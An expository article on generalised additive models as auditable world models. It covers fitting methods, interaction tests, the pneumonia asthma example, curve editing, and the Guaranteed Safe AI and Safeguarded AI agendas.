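# Generalised additive models as auditable world models, and the cost of forbidding interactions between inputs

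## What are an additive model and a learned world model?

A generalised additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up one contribution from each input. Each contribution is a curve that depends only on its own input, so a person can plot the whole model as a set of graphs. A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to compare possible actions before taking one.

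When a GAM serves as the world model, a person can inspect everything the model has learned about how actions change the system. But a plain sum cannot represent interactions, where the effect of changing one input depends on the value of another. For example, pressing a car's accelerator speeds the car up more in first gear than in fifth, and no sum of a pedal curve and a gear curve can reproduce that difference.

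### States, actions and rollouts

A small physical system makes the vocabulary concrete. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a page in the documentation of a library of test problems for learning agents, describes a car in a valley shaped like a sine wave. The car has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its state consists of two numbers, a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. There are three actions: accelerate left (coded 0), coast (1) and accelerate right (2). At each time step the simulator applies two rules:

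next velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

next position = position + next velocity

The cosine term is the pull of gravity along the slope. At its strongest, it is two and a half times the engine's push, so the car cannot drive straight up the hill. It has to roll back and forth to gather speed, and choosing the right moment to accelerate requires looking several steps ahead.

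Suppose the car is at rest at position −0.5 and accelerates right. The rules give a next velocity of 0.00082 and a next position of −0.49918, which is a one-step prediction. Putting these values back into the rules with the same action gives a velocity of 0.00164 and a position of −0.49754. A multi-step prediction made this way, by repeatedly feeding a model's output back in as its next input, is called a rollout.

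The rules are known here, but a world model is useful when they are not. A learner records many triples of state, action and next state, and fits a function to them. Researchers also use the term more widely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the concept "loosely defined" and includes video generators and learned simulators among its meanings. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this broad usage with a narrower one from reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), where a world model is a learned transition function together with a predictor of reward. The transition function is the part that concerns additive models. A GAM needs inputs the reader can interpret, such as position and velocity, and many current world models have none. They compress camera images into an internal code and predict how the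 code will change. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's safety problems, notes that the physical content of such a code may not be directly visible.

### The additive formula

Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced those straight-line terms with smooth functions whose form the data determine. For an outcome y and inputs x1 to xd, the model is:

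g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

E[y] is the expected outcome, the average value of y for the given inputs. The constant b is a baseline. Each f is a shape function, a function of one input that gives that input's contribution to the sum. Adding 5 to f1 and subtracting 5 from f2 would leave every prediction unchanged, so software usually shifts each shape function to average zero over the data and adds the amounts it removed to b.

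The link function g is a fixed increasing function that sets the scale on which the contributions add up. Wood, in *Generalized Additive Models*, gives the identity and the logarithm as examples. With the identity link, contributions are in the units of the outcome, such as metres or degrees. With a logarithmic link, they add on the log scale, so they multiply on the original scale. A contribution of 0.69 then doubles the expected outcome, whatever the other inputs are. Analysts can fit shape functions with splines, decision trees or small neural networks, and the formula is the same in each case.

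Mountain Car fits the formula with the identity link. When the outcome is the next velocity, the shape function for velocity is a straight line, the one for action takes three values (−0.001, 0 and 0.001), and the one for position is a cosine wave. Substituting the first rule into the second gives the next position as a sum of the same kind. Two GAMs, one for each state variable, therefore describe the motion exactly, as long as the car stays below the speed limit and away from the walls.

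### A test for interactions

Let f be a function of two inputs. Choose two values of the first input, a and a′, and two values of the second, b and b′ (here b is a value of an input and no longer the baseline). Then compute

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

The first two terms give the effect of moving the first input from a′ to a while the second input is held at b. The last two terms subtract the same effect at b′. If the total is zero for every choice of the four values, the effect of the first input does not depend on the second, so the two do not interact.

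This condition is equivalent to additivity. If f is a constant plus a function of each input, every part appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the total is zero. For the other direction, hold a′ and b′ fixed and rearrange the equation:

f(a, b) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b) − f(a′, b′)

The right-hand side is a function of a, plus a function of b, plus a constant. So any function that passes the test everywhere is a sum of one-variable functions. If even one set of four points has a non-zero total, no such sum can match the function exactly. With more than two inputs, the tester holds the others fixed and repeats the test at every setting of them. In a GAM, the test applies to g(E[y]), the scale on which the contributions add, so two inputs can interact on one scale and not on another.

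On Mountain Car, the test shows that additivity fails near the speed limit. In the open valley, away from that limit, switching from full left to full right raises the next velocity by 0.002 at every position and speed, so the four-point total is zero. But suppose the car is moving at 0.0695 at the bottom of the valley (position −0.52), where gravity has no effect. Accelerating left gives a next velocity of 0.0685. Accelerating right would give 0.0705, but the simulator caps it at 0.07, so the switch raises the next velocity by only 0.0015. For a car at rest the same switch raises it by 0.002, so the four-point total is 0.0015 − 0.002 = −0.0005.

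The walls matter much more, because the simulator sets the velocity to zero when the car hits one. A car coasting left at 0.05 keeps its speed at the bottom of the valley, but at position −1.19 it hits the wall and stops. Testing position against velocity at these two positions, with a car at rest for comparison, gives a total of about 0.048, more than two-thirds of the maximum speed. Contact, limits and saturation are common in physical systems, and even in this very simple one they make an otherwise exactly additive description inaccurate.

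### Readable models and explained models

A GAM can be read directly because its graphs are the model, and adding up their heights gives exactly the model's output. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, so researchers explain it after training by fitting a simpler model to its outputs or searching its internal activity for parts they recognise. Such an explanation is separate from the network, so it may match the network on every case that someone checked and differ from it elsewhere.

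That gap is more dangerous in a world model than in a model that sorts photographs, because a planner, a program that chooses actions, runs rollouts for many candidate sequences and picks the one with the best predicted result. Wang and colleagues note that this search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Those mistakes may be in places where nobody compared the explanation with the network. Errors also build up over a rollout. On level ground, a model that overstated each new velocity by 0.00001, a hundredth of the engine's push in Mountain Car, would misplace the car by 0.2 after 200 steps, because the error in position grows with the square of the number of steps.

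World models have uses besides planning. Wang and colleagues also describe systems that learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from imagined rollouts. Such a policy can keep the model's biases after the model is no longer in use. Other developers use a world model to evaluate a second system, and that evaluation is no more reliable than the model.

People who certify a system as safe want more than accurate forecasts. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that safety assurance depends on assumptions, causes, uncertainty and operating limits, which learned world models do not usually represent explicitly. For example, a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but an engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety, which is a causal question. A readable model helps because the engineer can see what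 it assumes, but a curve fitted to past driving records may still show only a correlation.

### World models in Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious role for an auditable world model, as part of a quantitative safety guarantee for AI systems. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The AI system itself can be unreadable, because the guarantee depends on these three components.

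The guarantee is therefore only as good as the world model. The paper calculates that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error probability of one in a thousand and 200 steps, this lower bound is about 82 per cent. This is the reason for the recommendation that the world model, or its relevant parts, should be auditable.

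Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made |
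| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, "fully audited by human domain experts" |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the safety specification must hold in every possible world |

Additive models look attractive at level 3, which requires a full audit, because a dozen graphs are much easier to audit than a network with millions of weights. But being readable is not enough for a GAM fitted to recorded data to reach level 3. It must also be causal and represent uncertainty, and experts must have checked it.

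The paper gives three replies to the obvious objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model: a model can include its own uncertainty, every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible. The last reply supports the existence of an accurate model, but not of one that people can read, and the paper concedes that there may be a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy where human behaviour is involved. It suggests letting the model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to cover all of them, which keeps the model readable but makes its predictions vaguer.

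Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has pursued this agenda since mid-2024 through a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. In late 2025 the programme changed course and stopped recruiting a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. The programme would instead widen its toolkit for "mathematical assurance and auditability". Nora Ammann later took over as director. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18m moved from machine learning to tooling. Ammann also thinks early international agreement is less likely than before on "gatekeepers", the verified checkpoints through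 which powerful AI was to be deployed.

Applications now start with cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, confirms that the agency dropped a planned second round of work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. Work on formal languages for world models continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists, for example, an active University of Bristol project called "Event Structures as World Models". Human auditing also remains part of the programme. Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the proving, which leaves people to check the specifications and assumptions on which the proofs rest.

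Outside the programme, support for the idea has grown faster than the number of working examples. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) also presents an agenda rather than a finished system. It proposes running verification throughout learning, so that a model carries an up-to-date measure of its own reliability.

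### What an audit has to do

Auditing a world model means finding out what it has learned, whether that is correct, and what it can and cannot predict. In practice an auditor has four jobs, and a model that suits one may not suit another.

The auditor has to read an input's effect, which an additive model of Mountain Car shows in a graph. Accelerating right adds 0.001 to the velocity, whatever the car's position or speed.

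The auditor also has to compare the effect with what people know about the system. The position curve should cross zero at the bottom of the valley and push the car back from either side, which anyone who knows how slopes work can check. Skipping this comparison is risky even when a model is fully explicit. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to write world models for nine simple games, as explicit lists or programs of states, actions and transitions. Of 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' reference model. The most common fault was structure that the reference did not contain. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the score can change when a model merely splits one state into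 two, but checking that a model runs is still a poor substitute for checking it against existing knowledge.

Safety proofs depend on bounding the model's output. In the open valley, the engine contributes at most 0.001 in either direction and gravity at most 0.0025, so no combination of state and action changes the velocity by more than 0.0035 in one step. The auditor finds this bound by adding the extremes of two curves, without searching through combinations.

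Finally, the auditor may have to correct an error. Suppose the training data came from a car that never climbed past position 0.3, so the position curve beyond that point is a guess. Someone who knows the shape of the hill can redraw that stretch. The edit changes the prediction at those positions for every velocity and action, and changes nothing anywhere else. The auditor wants this in the open valley, but not at the left-hand wall. The wall stops a moving car but has no effect on one at rest, so no single position curve is right for both.

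## How are shape functions learned and read?

The curves for Mountain Car follow from its published rules, but an analyst who has only recorded states, actions and outcomes must estimate them. Each record gives only the total outcome, not each input's contribution, so a fitting method has to divide that total among the inputs as well as draw each curve.

### Splines and backfitting

The oldest approach uses splines, which are chains of short polynomial pieces joined so that the curve has no visible corners. In practice, as the review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) describes, each shape function is a weighted sum of fixed building blocks called basis functions:

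f(x) = w1 B1(x) + w2 B2(x) + … + wP BP(x)

The basis functions B1 to BP are often smooth bumps spread along the input's range, and fitting the curve means estimating the weights. With enough bumps, a curve could pass through every record, noise included, so the analyst adds a penalty for bending. With the identity link, the fitted baseline b and curves are the ones that minimise

Σi [yi − b − f1(xi1) − … − fd(xid)]² + λ1 ∫ f1″(x)² dx + … + λd ∫ fd″(x)² dx

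The first term sums the squared prediction errors over all records i. Each integral measures how much a curve bends, and is zero for a straight line. λ controls how heavily bending is penalised. When λ is zero, the curves can fit the noise in the data. As λ grows, each curve approaches a straight line and the model approaches an ordinary linear regression.

Hastie and Tibshirani fitted the first GAMs by a procedure called backfitting:

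1. Set the baseline to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick an input. From each outcome, subtract the baseline and the other inputs' curves.
3. Smooth the remainders against the chosen input and shift the result to average zero. This is the input's new curve.
4. Move to the next input, and keep cycling until the curves stop changing.

Four records from Mountain Car show why the cycling matters. Velocities are rounded and given in thousandths. Gravity has no effect at the bottom of the valley (position −0.52) and reduces velocity by 2 at position −0.21, on the right-hand slope. Accelerating right increases velocity by 1.

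| Position | Action | Change in velocity | Remainder after the position curve | Prediction after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.52 | coast | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| −0.52 | coast | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| −0.52 | right | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.21 | right | −1 | 0 | −0.67 |

Coasting has an average outcome of 0. Accelerating right does too, because the car accelerated once on level ground and once uphill. Anyone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that the engine does nothing.

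Backfitting corrects this. Each input has only two values here, so smoothing amounts to averaging the records that share a value. The baseline is 0. The outcomes of the three records at the bottom of the valley average 0.33, and the outcome of the one on the slope is −1, which gives the position curve. Subtracting this curve leaves the remainders in the fourth column, which average −0.33 for coasting and 0.33 for accelerating right. The differences between these averages give estimated effects of 0.67 for the engine and −1.33 for the slope after one pass. The second pass refits the position curve after subtracting the engine's estimated contribution, and the estimates move to 0.89 and −1.78. Each further pass cuts the remaining error to a third. The curves settle at 0.5 and −1.5 for the two positions and at −0.5 and 0.5 for the two actions, which reproduces all four outcomes.

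This works because the car both coasted and accelerated at the bottom of the valley. If it had only coasted there and only accelerated on the slope, no number of passes could separate the engine's effect from gravity's. That would be an extreme case of concurvity, where curves of the other inputs can approximate the curve of one input.

With backfitting, the analyst has to choose how much to smooth. Current software usually estimates all the weights together by maximising a penalised likelihood, and estimates the amount of smoothing (the λ values) from the same data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that thin-plate regression splines also remove the need to place the joins by hand. All these methods produce smooth curves, which suit a force like gravity but round off a sudden threshold.

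### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from thousands of very small decision trees, which sort records by yes-or-no questions. If a tree has three end points and all its questions concern one input, its output is a staircase with three levels.

*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the training procedure. The program starts from a constant prediction. It fits a small tree to the current errors using only the first input, and adds one hundredth of that tree's output to the model. It then recalculates the errors and repeats the process with each of the other inputs in turn. In the paper's model, this cycle could repeat up to 5,000 times, but training stopped early if predictions on held-out records had not improved for 50 cycles. Each tree uses only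 one input, so adding up all the trees for an input gives its shape function. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) also explains that each correction changes only one component, so the model remains a readable sum however long training continues.

When inputs are correlated, the tiny steps mean that the order of the inputs makes little difference. The first backfitting pass above fitted position first, so it attributed to position everything that position could explain. Boosting would attribute only a hundredth of that to position before fitting the action. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) gives correlated inputs as the reason for this round-robin training.

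The finished curve is a staircase with many small steps, which can follow a sharp threshold but may also fit noise. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to penalise the number of steps. *ParamBoost* (2026) keeps the boosting but replaces the flat steps with pieces of cubic polynomials, so the curve can slope and bend between joins.

### Neural additive and neural basis models

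*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each input its own small neural network. Every network takes in one number and puts out one number, and the model adds the outputs. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error of the sum, rather than cycling through the inputs. Although one of these networks has about 6,400 weights, its function can be shown on a graph because it has only one input.

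Neural networks built from standard units, called ReLUs, tend to fit smooth curves. Agarwal and colleagues showed this with deliberately jagged data. They assigned a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 to each of 100 evenly spaced input values, then sampled 100 yes-or-no labels at each value. The ReLU network fit a fairly smooth curve to these data. They then designed a unit, called ExU, that multiplies its input by e^w, where w is a trainable weight, so a small change in w can make the curve much steeper. Networks of ExUs fit the jumps much more closely.

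The more important result for an auditor came from intensive-care records, where models with ExU units learned much jumpier curves than models with standard units. Both scored about 0.829 on the same accuracy measure, so the score gave no reason to prefer either set of curves, even though a doctor might read them quite differently. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, report that standard units seemed to perform better in practice in later work.

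A separate network for every input becomes expensive. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, returned to the idea behind splines, a weighted sum of basis functions, but let a single network learn the basis functions and shared them across all inputs:

fi(x) = ai1 h1(x) + ai2 h2(x) + … + aiB hB(x)

Only the weights a are specific to each input i. With 100 shared functions and ten inputs, this neural basis model and a neural additive model both have about 64,000 parameters. With 100 inputs, it has about 73,000, compared with about 640,000 for the neural additive model. Radenovic and colleagues also found its curves more stable. When they retrained neural additive models from different random starting points, the curves often diverged, especially where data were sparse.

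Recent work has extended both designs to problems with more inputs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of curves in advance and selects during training which inputs get one. Each curve starts with a weighted mixture of all the inputs, and the weights gradually concentrate on a single input. A model with 50 curves ran quickly even with 50,000 inputs, whereas the original designs slowed down beyond about 1,000. It also has only 50 graphs to read instead of thousands. On six classification problems, the new models matched or beat other additive models.

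*BAM* (2026) argues that a free-form curve can be hard to interpret even when plotted, so it restricts its shape functions to compact formulas.

### Heights, importance and uncertainty

Because each curve averages zero over the training data, its height shows an effect relative to the training average. In the four-row example, the action curve is −0.5 for coasting, even though a coasting engine does nothing. The engine's push is the difference between the curve's heights for the two actions, which is 1. To find an action's effect, an auditor should therefore compare heights along the curve rather than measure them from zero. Centring the curves also lets the analyst delete a whole curve without changing the average score.

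To find the curves that matter most, analysts commonly use the average size of a curve's contribution:

importance of input j = average over the records of |fj(xj)|

In the example, position scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.75 and action scores 0.5. Another version uses the variance of the contributions. Both measures depend on how often each situation occurs in the data, which is a weakness in safety work. A curve that is flat except for a contribution of −50 in one record out of 1,000 has an importance of only about 0.1 on the first measure. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, list alternatives, including the largest contribution a curve can make to any case and the accuracy lost when it is removed, and found that a combination works well. The largest contribution is the measure to use for rare dangers.

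Large models have too many terms to present in full, so the terms have to be ranked. Caruana and colleagues built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They showed only the six terms that added most risk for each of three patients. The model is still additive, but nobody has audited all of it, as a world model would require.

A plot also needs to show where the curve is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues overlaid the curves from many training runs to show where the runs disagree, and shaded the background by the amount of data to show where records are scarce. Caruana and colleagues refitted their pneumonia model on 100 random resamples of the data and drew error bars one standard deviation wide.

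Bands made by resampling can be far too narrow. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, tested them on artificial data, where the true function was known. The 95 per cent intervals around an EBM's overall prediction contained the true value only 29 per cent of the time with five inputs and 51 per cent with twenty. Fang and colleagues changed the training so that the model averages its trees instead of summing them, which let them derive the distribution of the errors. The resulting intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, but with five inputs they were nearly seven times as wide as the resampled ones, and the predictions were somewhat less accurate. The derivation assumes that the true function is additive, so even these intervals leave out any error caused by a missing interaction.

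### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of a curve exposing a dangerous error began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

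Another method in the same project produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

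The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have fixed that error, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not find out which similar errors remained. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression because people could inspect it, even though it was less accurate.

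Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used boosted trees to fit a GA2M, a GAM with some added pairwise terms, each a function of two inputs. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 for a plain GAM, 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Using a readable model did not lower the AUC on this dataset, although the differences are small.

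The asthma graph had two points, and the one for patients with asthma showed lower risk. Anyone with medical training could see that this was wrong. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed reduced risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these results too, and recommended investigating before editing either graph.

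The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but no patient had a recorded value in that range because the hospitals had coded normal rates as zero. The flat section is therefore not evidence that heart rate makes no difference there. The age curve was flat up to 50, rose steeply from 66 to 90, and had small jumps at about 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and the second might be an artefact. A spline model of the same patients showed the general rise with age but not these details, and its accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the extra detail was real, though they did not claim to know which jumps were.

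Curve heights in this model are in log-odds, so adding a height multiplies the odds of death. Suppose the baseline risk is 10 per cent. The age curve contributes about +0.35 at age 86, which raises the risk of an otherwise average patient to 13.6 per cent. For a patient under 50 it contributes −0.27, which lowers the risk to 7.8 per cent.

The analyst can edit the model by deleting the asthma curve, so that the diagnosis no longer affects the score, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If the curve had put asthmatic patients 0.3 below zero on the log-odds scale and a doctor moved them to 0.2 above zero, their predicted odds of death would rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, and no other patient's score would change. The right height has to come from medical knowledge, because the records contain too few untreated asthmatic patients to show it. Retraining without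 the asthma input would be worse, because the remaining curves would change and a correlated input such as wheezing could pick up the same misleading pattern.

World models can fail in the same way. The hospital needed to know what would happen to asthmatic patients if they were sent home, but the data recorded what happened to them in intensive care. The model had no input for treatment, which was the action. If a skilled driver always slows down on ice and the training data omit braking, a model fitted to those data will show ice as safe.

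### Correcting a curve by hand

Hsiao and colleagues turned this kind of repair into a procedure. They trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict lateral spreading, in which shaken, waterlogged ground slides sideways. The inputs were groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope and distance from a river, and the model included a term for every pair of inputs. The groundwater curve lowered the predicted chance of spreading where the water was very shallow, which contradicts the physics. It did so because only 21 training sites had water within 0.7 metres of the surface, and two of those had spread.

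To correct a curve, the researchers marked the stretches that agreed with physics, fitted an S-shaped curve to them, and replaced the original with it. For distance from a river, they drew a single step by hand, because a riverbank either gives the ground room to slide or does not. Each pairwise term is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The researchers rebuilt the three grids that involved the corrected inputs, but replaced only the cells that differed greatly from the new curves. In the grid for groundwater and shaking, they replaced about 12 per cent of the cells.

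Editing the curves lowered accuracy on test sites from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. False alarms rose from 6.9 to 12.2 per cent of the sites, while missed cases hardly changed. Hsiao and colleagues consider this loss acceptable in exchange for physical consistency. One of their examples suggests that the repair was only partial. A strongly shaken site 90 metres from a river had not spread. The original model classified it correctly, but only because a pairwise term treated strong shaking near a river as protective. The edited model corrected the physics but misclassified the site. The likely explanation is a missing input, such as soil type, which redrawing curves cannot supply. The test sites also come from the same earthquake as the training data and share its peculiarities, so a different earthquake would be a fairer test of the edited model.

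### Language models as readers

Checking hundreds of curves against expert knowledge takes a long time, but language models can do part of the work. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted each curve into a text list of input ranges and heights. Because the model is additive, each curve can be interpreted separately, so they could give the lists to OpenAI's GPT-4 one at a time. The full pneumonia model took up 43,592 tokens (word fragments), more than GPT-4 could then read at once, but no single graph took more than 2,345.

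GPT-4 read 64 of 75 graph heights correctly, found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs, and recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell. It also wrongly put 9 of 50 other curves in that category, though most of them nearly fit it. The older GPT-3.5 read 3 of the 75 heights correctly. Models have improved a lot since then, but a short program can answer all these questions exactly, so a safety proof should use the program.

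Language models are more useful for comparing a curve with background knowledge. When asked for anything surprising in the pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk fell at very high levels, where patients are usually sicker. It suggested two explanations, scarce data and more aggressive treatment, the second of which is the same problem as with asthma. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful.

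A language model might also answer from its training data and ignore the graph. Bordt and colleagues tested for this by swapping the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4's answer described the swapped effect and noted that it was counterintuitive. They also turned every curve of a flower-classification model upside down, and GPT-4's answers still matched the graphs. These were a few trials on famous datasets, and Bordt and colleagues recommend treating the answers as hypotheses for experts to check.

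More recent work also uses language models to create the inputs. A string of DNA letters, for example, provides no inputs that a person can interpret. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose short, readable computations on the sequence, such as how often one letter follows another. It fits additive models, decision trees and other readable models to the results and cuts each down to ten inputs. It then checks whether each input reappears when the model is refitted on random subsamples, whether it predicts the outcome on its own, and how much accuracy drops without it. A written report summarises the findings.

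One test was to identify the stretches of mouse DNA that first regain a gene-silencing mark after a drug has removed it. The ten-input models reached an AUC of up to 0.87, and a single input, the density of the letter C followed by G, reached 0.84 alone. Biologists already knew that this density matters, so the language model might have proposed it from memory. Saveliev and colleagues therefore repeated the test without giving the names of the mark and the proteins involved, and the models again selected the same input. A linear model that used no inputs from the language model selected it too.

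## How is an additive model made to predict dynamics?

The pneumonia model predicts a single outcome, but a world model has to predict every number in the next state. As with Mountain Car, the standard approach is to fit one GAM per state variable, all with the same inputs. Their shape functions form a grid of curves, with one row per predicted variable and one column per input. The curve in row j and column k shows how variable k affects variable j over one time step.

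Each GAM can predict either the next value of its variable or the change in that value. With the identity link, both versions can represent the same systems, because the next value is the current value plus the change. The grids differ only where a variable affects itself: the curve for the next value contains an extra straight line of slope 1. For Mountain Car in the open valley, the grid of changes (before centring) is:

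| | Position p | Velocity v | Action a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in velocity | −0.0025 cos(3p) | 0 | 0.001 (a − 1) |
| Change in position | −0.0025 cos(3p) | v | 0.001 (a − 1) |

Predicting the change in each variable, rather than its next value, makes the graphs easier to read. Position ranges over 1.8 units, so a plot of the next position against the current one would look like a straight line, and gravity's contribution of at most 0.0025 would be invisible. Predicting changes also gives the model a sensible default, since a grid of zeros predicts no change.

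The number of graphs grows quickly. Two state variables and one action need six, while ten state variables and two actions need 120.

### A grid with a control input

*xFODE* (Keçeci and Kumbasar, 2026) fitted such grids to recordings from five engineering systems, including a hair dryer, a steam engine and an electric-vehicle battery. The recordings contain control inputs and one or two outputs, but not a full state. *xFODE* therefore built the state from the latest reading and its change since the previous reading. For three of the systems, it added the change in that change. The columns then correspond to the output's position, velocity and acceleration.

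Each curve blends five straight lines, and only two neighbouring lines contribute at any input value, so an auditor can trace the curve's value there to two simple rules. This restriction raised the error slightly on all five datasets compared with letting the lines overlap freely.

Because errors build up over a rollout, Keçeci and Kumbasar trained their model on 20-step rollouts from recorded states, adjusting all the curves to reduce the total error over those steps. They compared its multi-step predictions on test data with those of a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Over 20 training runs, the additive model had the lower average error on a two-tank system and the steam engine, and the network did slightly better on some other systems. The steam-engine recording has only 250 training samples, which may favour the additive model because it has fewer parameters.

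### Additive differential equations

Scientists often describe a system by its rates of change instead of by steps. In an additive differential equation, each rate is a sum of one-variable functions:

dxj/dt = bj + fj1(x1) + fj2(x2) + … + fjp(xp)

Here p is the number of variables. The grid works as before, except that each curve shows an effect on a rate. The equation doesn't include an action, but an analyst could add one as another column.

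The data rarely include the rates, so the modeller usually has to estimate them. Suppose a sensor reads a position every 0.01 seconds with an error of up to 1 millimetre. Subtracting consecutive readings and dividing by 0.01 gives a velocity that may be wrong by up to 200 millimetres per second. Smoothing the readings first helps, but the estimated rates remain less accurate than the estimated positions.

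Chen, Shojaie and Witten (2016), in *Network Reconstruction From High Dimensional Ordinary Differential Equations*, avoided estimating rates by integrating both sides:

xj(t) = xj(0) + bj t + ∫ fj1(x1(u)) du + … + ∫ fjp(xp(u)) du

Each integral runs from time 0 to t. The left-hand side is now something the sensor measures. Their method, called GRADE, has four steps:

1. Fit a smooth trajectory through the noisy readings of each variable.
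2. Write each shape function as a weighted sum of basis functions, and integrate every basis function along the smoothed trajectories.
3. Find the weights for which the integrals best reproduce the original readings, subject to a penalty.
4. Draw an arrow from variable k to variable j wherever the curve fjk is not zero.

The penalty, known as a group lasso, removes whole curves. It measures the typical size of each curve's integrated contribution (the square root of its average square over the readings), adds up these sizes and multiplies the total by λ. The case of a single weight w shows why this can produce exact zeros. If the best fit without the penalty is w = c, minimising ½(w − c)² + λ|w| moves w from c towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 2 becomes 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0. A penalty on w² would shrink the small weight but not remove it.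 GRADE treats all the weights of one curve as a group, so the penalty either keeps the curve or removes it from the grid. It also shrinks the curves it keeps, so their heights understate the effects unless the analyst refits them without the penalty.

Chen and colleagues proved that the probability that GRADE finds exactly the right arrows approaches 1 as the readings become denser, even if there are far more variables than readings. But the proof assumes that the true rates are additive, that each variable has few influences and none of them is too weak, and that there is no concurvity.

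### Tests on simulated and biological networks

In 400 simulations of a truly additive system with ten variables, GRADE recovered more of the true arrows than two earlier methods that estimate rates, NeRDS and SA-ODE. A harder test used five pairs of predators and prey, whose rates are not additive:

rate of change of prey = 2 × prey − v × prey × predators

rate of change of predators = v × prey × predators − 2 × predators

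GRADE could still find the true arrows when the influences were strong enough, and more starting points improved the results. Chen and colleagues made the task easier by using noise-free data and adjusting the penalty to leave 20 arrows, the correct number. Finding a correct arrow does not guarantee a correct curve, because in these equations one predator removes twice as many prey when the prey population is twice as large, and no single curve for predators can represent that.

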